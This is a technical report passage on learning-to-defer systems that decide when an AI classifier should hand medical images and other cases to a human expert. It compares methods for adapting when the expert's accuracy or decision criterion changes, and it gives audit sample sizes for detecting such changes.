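Refitting the deferral part may not be enough if the classifier was trained to complement the expert. If the classifier can learn the right probabilities for all cases, then in theory the best classifier stays the same when an expert changes. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, derive the same result for a system that serves many experts. But a small classifier, or one with little training data, may do better to concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong, because its mistakes on deferred cases don't affect the system's accuracy.

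Designers can control how far the classifier specialises. Mozannar and Sontag's training method weights the classifier's errors on cases the expert got right by a factor α. Mou and colleagues set α to 1, so these cases count in full. If α is close to 0, training does little to make the classifier accurate on them.

Suppose a specialised classifier is right on 90% of dense images, where the radiologist used to be weak, and no better than chance on fatty ones. Before the swap, the system sends her all the fatty images and classifies all the dense ones itself. The table compares this classifier with the general one used so far.

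| | Before the swap | After, deferral part refitted | After, classifier retrained too |
|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Specialised classifier | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Refitting the deferral part does not improve the specialised system. After the swap, she is right on only 70% of fatty images and the classifier on 50%. She and the classifier are equally good on dense images, so her new skill there does not lower the system's error. Bringing the error back to 10% requires retraining the classifier on fatty images.

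Specialisation therefore works best with an expert who stays the same. If designers expect the expert to change, they can train the classifier on its own and fit the deferral part afterwards, as CoDoC does with an existing diagnostic AI. This loses some accuracy at first, but a later change in the expert affects only the deferral part.

### Changes that follow a schedule

Some changes recur often enough for a system to learn them in advance. Mou and colleagues built two systems that account for how far an expert is into a session. One has a separate deferral output for each time step, and the other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases. The table compares both with a standard deferral system that ignores time. The X-ray figures are areas under the ROC curve, and the others are accuracies.

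| Task and expert | Ignores time | Output for each time step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Abusive tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Abusive tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Abusive tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
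| Photographs, real answers of annotator 454 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Photographs, real answers of annotator 1004 | 89.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Photographs, real answers of annotator 54 | 95.3% | 95.6% | 96.1% |

The X-ray gains depend on exaggerated drift in the expert's accuracy. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts differed more from the final version as the day went on. They first scaled the pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, between about 0.70 and 0.89, but this drift was too small to change the deferral decisions. They then amplified it until accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 1.00 in general radiology, which they describe as a stress test. The gains show that the systems can follow a large change in accuracy, but not that ordinary fatigue is enough to make them worthwhile.

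Mou and colleagues also explain that tracking changes in an expert's accuracy can help only when her accuracy crosses the classifier's. If she is always better than the classifier on a case, or always worse, the right choice about whether to defer to her stays the same, however much her accuracy drifts.

None of these simulations separates criterion from skill. The simulated radiologist errs at the same rate on positive and negative X-rays, so her criterion is always 0 and only her d′ changes. Her d′ is 1.83 at her average accuracy of 0.82 in general radiology, and 0 at an accuracy of 0.50. The other two tasks have more than two classes, so a single yes/no criterion does not apply.

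The replayed photograph labels are the only test in which the expert found some cases harder than others. The recurrent network's gains were close to those with simulated experts, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the gain for annotator 54 was not statistically significant. The annotators were also unusual, because Mou and colleagues chose them from 18 people, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

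Feedback on the expert's earlier answers contributed little to these gains, and even less when it was wrong or late. For annotator 454, its contribution fell from 0.36 percentage points to 0.27 when the researchers reversed 30% of the outcomes at random, and to 0.15 when they delivered feedback only every ten cases. Delay would be a serious problem in breast screening, where a hospital may not learn of a missed cancer for months.

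A learned schedule can even make results worse when the expert departs from it. Mou and colleagues ran the systems for ten steps beyond their training sessions. When annotator 54's simulated accuracy was ten points lower than at the end of the training pattern, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time. The simpler design, which reused its last deferral output, did slightly better than the system that ignored time in every such test. A change caused by adopting an AI is more like this departure than like daily fatigue, because it happens once and the old records contain no example of it.

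*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system whose inputs are the image and, instead of the time, the amount of work the expert has already done. Each deferral adds to that work, so sending her a case now can make her less accurate on later ones. The designers therefore train the system by reinforcement learning, which scores a whole sequence of decisions instead of one case at a time. According to Mou and colleagues, the system models the expert with a formula that converts workload into accuracy. That formula cannot distinguish a tired radiologist who sees less from one who has become more willing to call an image positive.

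### Learning after every case

Other systems have no fixed training period and keep adjusting while in use. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) tested one such system on 100,000 news articles in four categories. After each article, the system learned only whether the answer it had used was right, not what the other experts would have said.

This experiment comes closest to the swap between fatty and dense images. Each of three simulated experts began with perfect accuracy in two categories and guessed in the others. Their strengths gradually shifted over the 100,000 articles, so that one expert, for example, went from knowing categories 1 and 2 to knowing 3 and 4. The experts were also sometimes unavailable. The system continued to choose experts who were usually right on the articles it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose during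 the drift. However, it started untrained, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if the experts had stayed the same.

The types in this experiment are the true answers, whereas breast density is visible before anyone knows the answer. When the types are the true answers, a shift in criterion on a yes/no task can look like a change in expertise. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of cancers and 50% of healthy images, and later on 50% of cancers and 95% of healthy images. Her d′ is 1.68 both times. Only her criterion has moved, from −0.84 to 0.84, so re-estimating H and F would be enough. With four categories, the experiment cannot separate criterion from skill in this way.

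Dang and colleagues prove a limit on how many more mistakes such a system makes than the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Under certain assumptions, this excess grows no faster than the number of cases raised to the power ⅔, so the limit on the average excess per case halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. But a fixed rule is a weak benchmark if experts swap strengths halfway through, unless the rule uses time as an input.

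The system sometimes acts at random to keep learning about options it rarely uses. It does this half the time at first and about 3% of the time by the end, or for roughly 6,000 of the 100,000 articles in total. The random actions include announcing a category without any evidence for it. No hospital could diagnose patients that way, although it could send a random share of cases to a radiologist as an audit. Reading 100,000 cases is also unrealistic for one expert, since the 389 radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study read about 117,000 scans between them.

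In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid random actions by making more use of old records. They assume that conditions switch between a few hidden states, called regimes, each with its own pattern of expert performance. Their model learns the regimes from an archive containing every expert's forecasts. Once the system is in use, the learned parameters stay fixed and only its estimates of the current situation change. This is closer to recalibration than to retraining, as this report uses those terms.

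The experts in this study are forecasting programs rather than people, and the size of their forecast errors changes. They don't give yes/no answers, so the distinction between criterion and skill does not apply. On three real time series, the system had a lower total of squared error and any fees for consulting experts than each of eight competing methods. Its total was 1% to 10% lower than the best competitor's. In simulated data with real switches between regimes, allowing for the switches cut the total by 43%.

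When the system observes one expert, it also updates its estimates for the others, because the archive shows how their performance varies together. This would be useful in a hospital. Within a regime, observing one expert reduces the variance of the estimate for another by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.6 between two radiologists' performance would give a 36% reduction. But the model can recognise only regimes like those in its archive, and an archive from before the AI arrived would not include how radiologists read after months of using it.

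### Treating a changed expert as a new one

Hospital radiologists come and go, and a standard deferral system needs retraining whenever a new one arrives. To avoid this, Tailor and colleagues train a single system on many experts. Its deferral part takes two inputs: the case and a small set of the current expert's past decisions, along with the correct answers. One version briefly fine-tunes a model of a typical expert on these decisions. Another turns them into a numerical summary and can give more weight to past cases that resemble the present one.

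The swap example shows why a few decisions can be enough. Suppose the system has learned in training that radiologists have either the old pattern of strengths or the new one. Each decision with a known outcome then favours one of the two patterns, and after 20 such decisions the odds in favour of the right one would typically be about 15 to 1. Learning the difference between fatty and dense images from scratch would take far more cases, but the system has already learned it from other people's decisions.

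If the system instead modeled every radiologist as the average of the two patterns, it would use an accuracy of 80% for all images and have an error rate of 16%. Tailor and colleagues use this kind of average-expert model as a baseline.

The system could treat a radiologist who has changed as a new expert, and Tailor and colleagues mention illness as one reason to do this for a known radiologist. However, the method assumes that new experts come from the same population as those in the training data. If no radiologist in that data had used an AI, the effects of using one may not match any pattern the system has learned. A hospital could reduce this risk by including in the training data radiologists from other hospitals who already work with the same AI.

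The method also needs many experts' answers for training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces this need by using a model to predict, from a few real answers, how each expert would have answered cases she never saw. The deferral system then trains on these predictions. In tests on three datasets, it performed nearly as well as a system trained with full information. However, the predictions depend on the quality of the sample of real answers. If the sample contained no dense images, it would offer little evidence of how well the radiologist reads them.

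Both of these studies use a different expert from one test to the next. Tailor and colleagues' system, which they tested on general photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, estimates only the probability that the expert is right on a given case. A change in her criterion changes which cases she gets right, so it can affect the system's decisions, but the system does not identify the cause.

### Choosing a remedy

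A hospital can use audit cases with known outcomes to find out which kind of change has occurred. The cases should come from a random audit, and the radiologist should see the same information as in her normal work. The regression used earlier to measure the effect of an AI then needs only a small modification:

P(yes) = Φ[(d′ + δ)x − (c + κ)]

Here d′ and c are the values that the old model implies for each type of case, and x is ½ or −½ as before. The analyst fits several versions. In the first, δ and κ are both 0, so nothing has changed. In the others, either the criterion shifts by κ or skill shifts by δ, and the shift is either the same on all cases or different for each type. Another version can let both shift at once.

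Versions with more free numbers always fit at least as well, so each number has to earn its place. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts the logarithm of the number of cases for every extra number, which is about 6 for 400 cases. The table shows how much each version should improve the fit with 400 audit cases, divided equally between fatty and dense and between cancers and healthy images. The radiologist starts with the rates she had before the swap. (The improvement is twice the rise in the log-likelihood. Chance adds about 1 for each free number.)

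| What has really changed | c shifted | d′ shifted | c shifted by type | d′ shifted by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c falls by 0.33 on both types | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| d′ rises by 0.67 on both types | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| c falls by 0.33 on one type and rises by 0.33 on the other | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| d′ swaps between the types | 0 | 1 | 0 | 108 |
| Penalty | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

In each row, the right version has the highest value after the penalty. The two versions that apply one shift to all cases can detect almost none of the changes that go in opposite directions on the two types of case. They would miss even the swap, which is by far the largest change in the table.

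The analyst should then compare the radiologist's answer in each audit case with the fitted probability of a yes, and test whether the features of the image predict the difference in cases that she did not use for the fit. If they do, the change depends on something that nobody has recorded as a type. The next table gives the remedy for each result and the number of cases, half of them positive, needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It treats the old values as known, which is reasonable if they come from a large set of past decisions.

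| Result of the audit | Smallest adequate remedy | Audit cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| No version beats the old model | Leave the system as it is | – |
| c shifts by 0.33, or d′ by 0.67, on all cases | Re-estimate that number | About 160 |
| The same shift, but on only one of two recorded types | Re-estimate the rates for each type | About 600 |
| d′ swaps between two recorded types | Re-estimate the rates for each type | About 40 |
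| Image features predict the remaining errors | Refit the deferral part | Often thousands |
| The classifier is weak where the expert has become weak | Retrain the classifier, then refit the deferral part | Often thousands |

The number of cases needed for refitting depends on how many distinctions the deferral part has to learn. One compromise is to sort the images into perhaps ten groups, using features the classifier already computes, and treat each group as a type. At 160 cases per group, this takes 1,600 cases. Testing ten groups separately at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so the analyst should confirm any finding on new cases.

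Few radiologists will judge enough cancers for this in ordinary screening, since 300 cancers would require about 260,000 unselected mammograms at the Australian incidence. Test sets with extra cancers and combined audits of several radiologists can provide enough cases, but they have the drawbacks already described.

The changes that are hardest to detect usually add the least error. If the expert's accuracy on a type of image falls from 90% to 70%, keeping the old band adds four percentage points of error on that type, and about 25 cases are enough to detect the fall. If her accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, keeping the old band adds only a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting the fall takes more than 500 cases.
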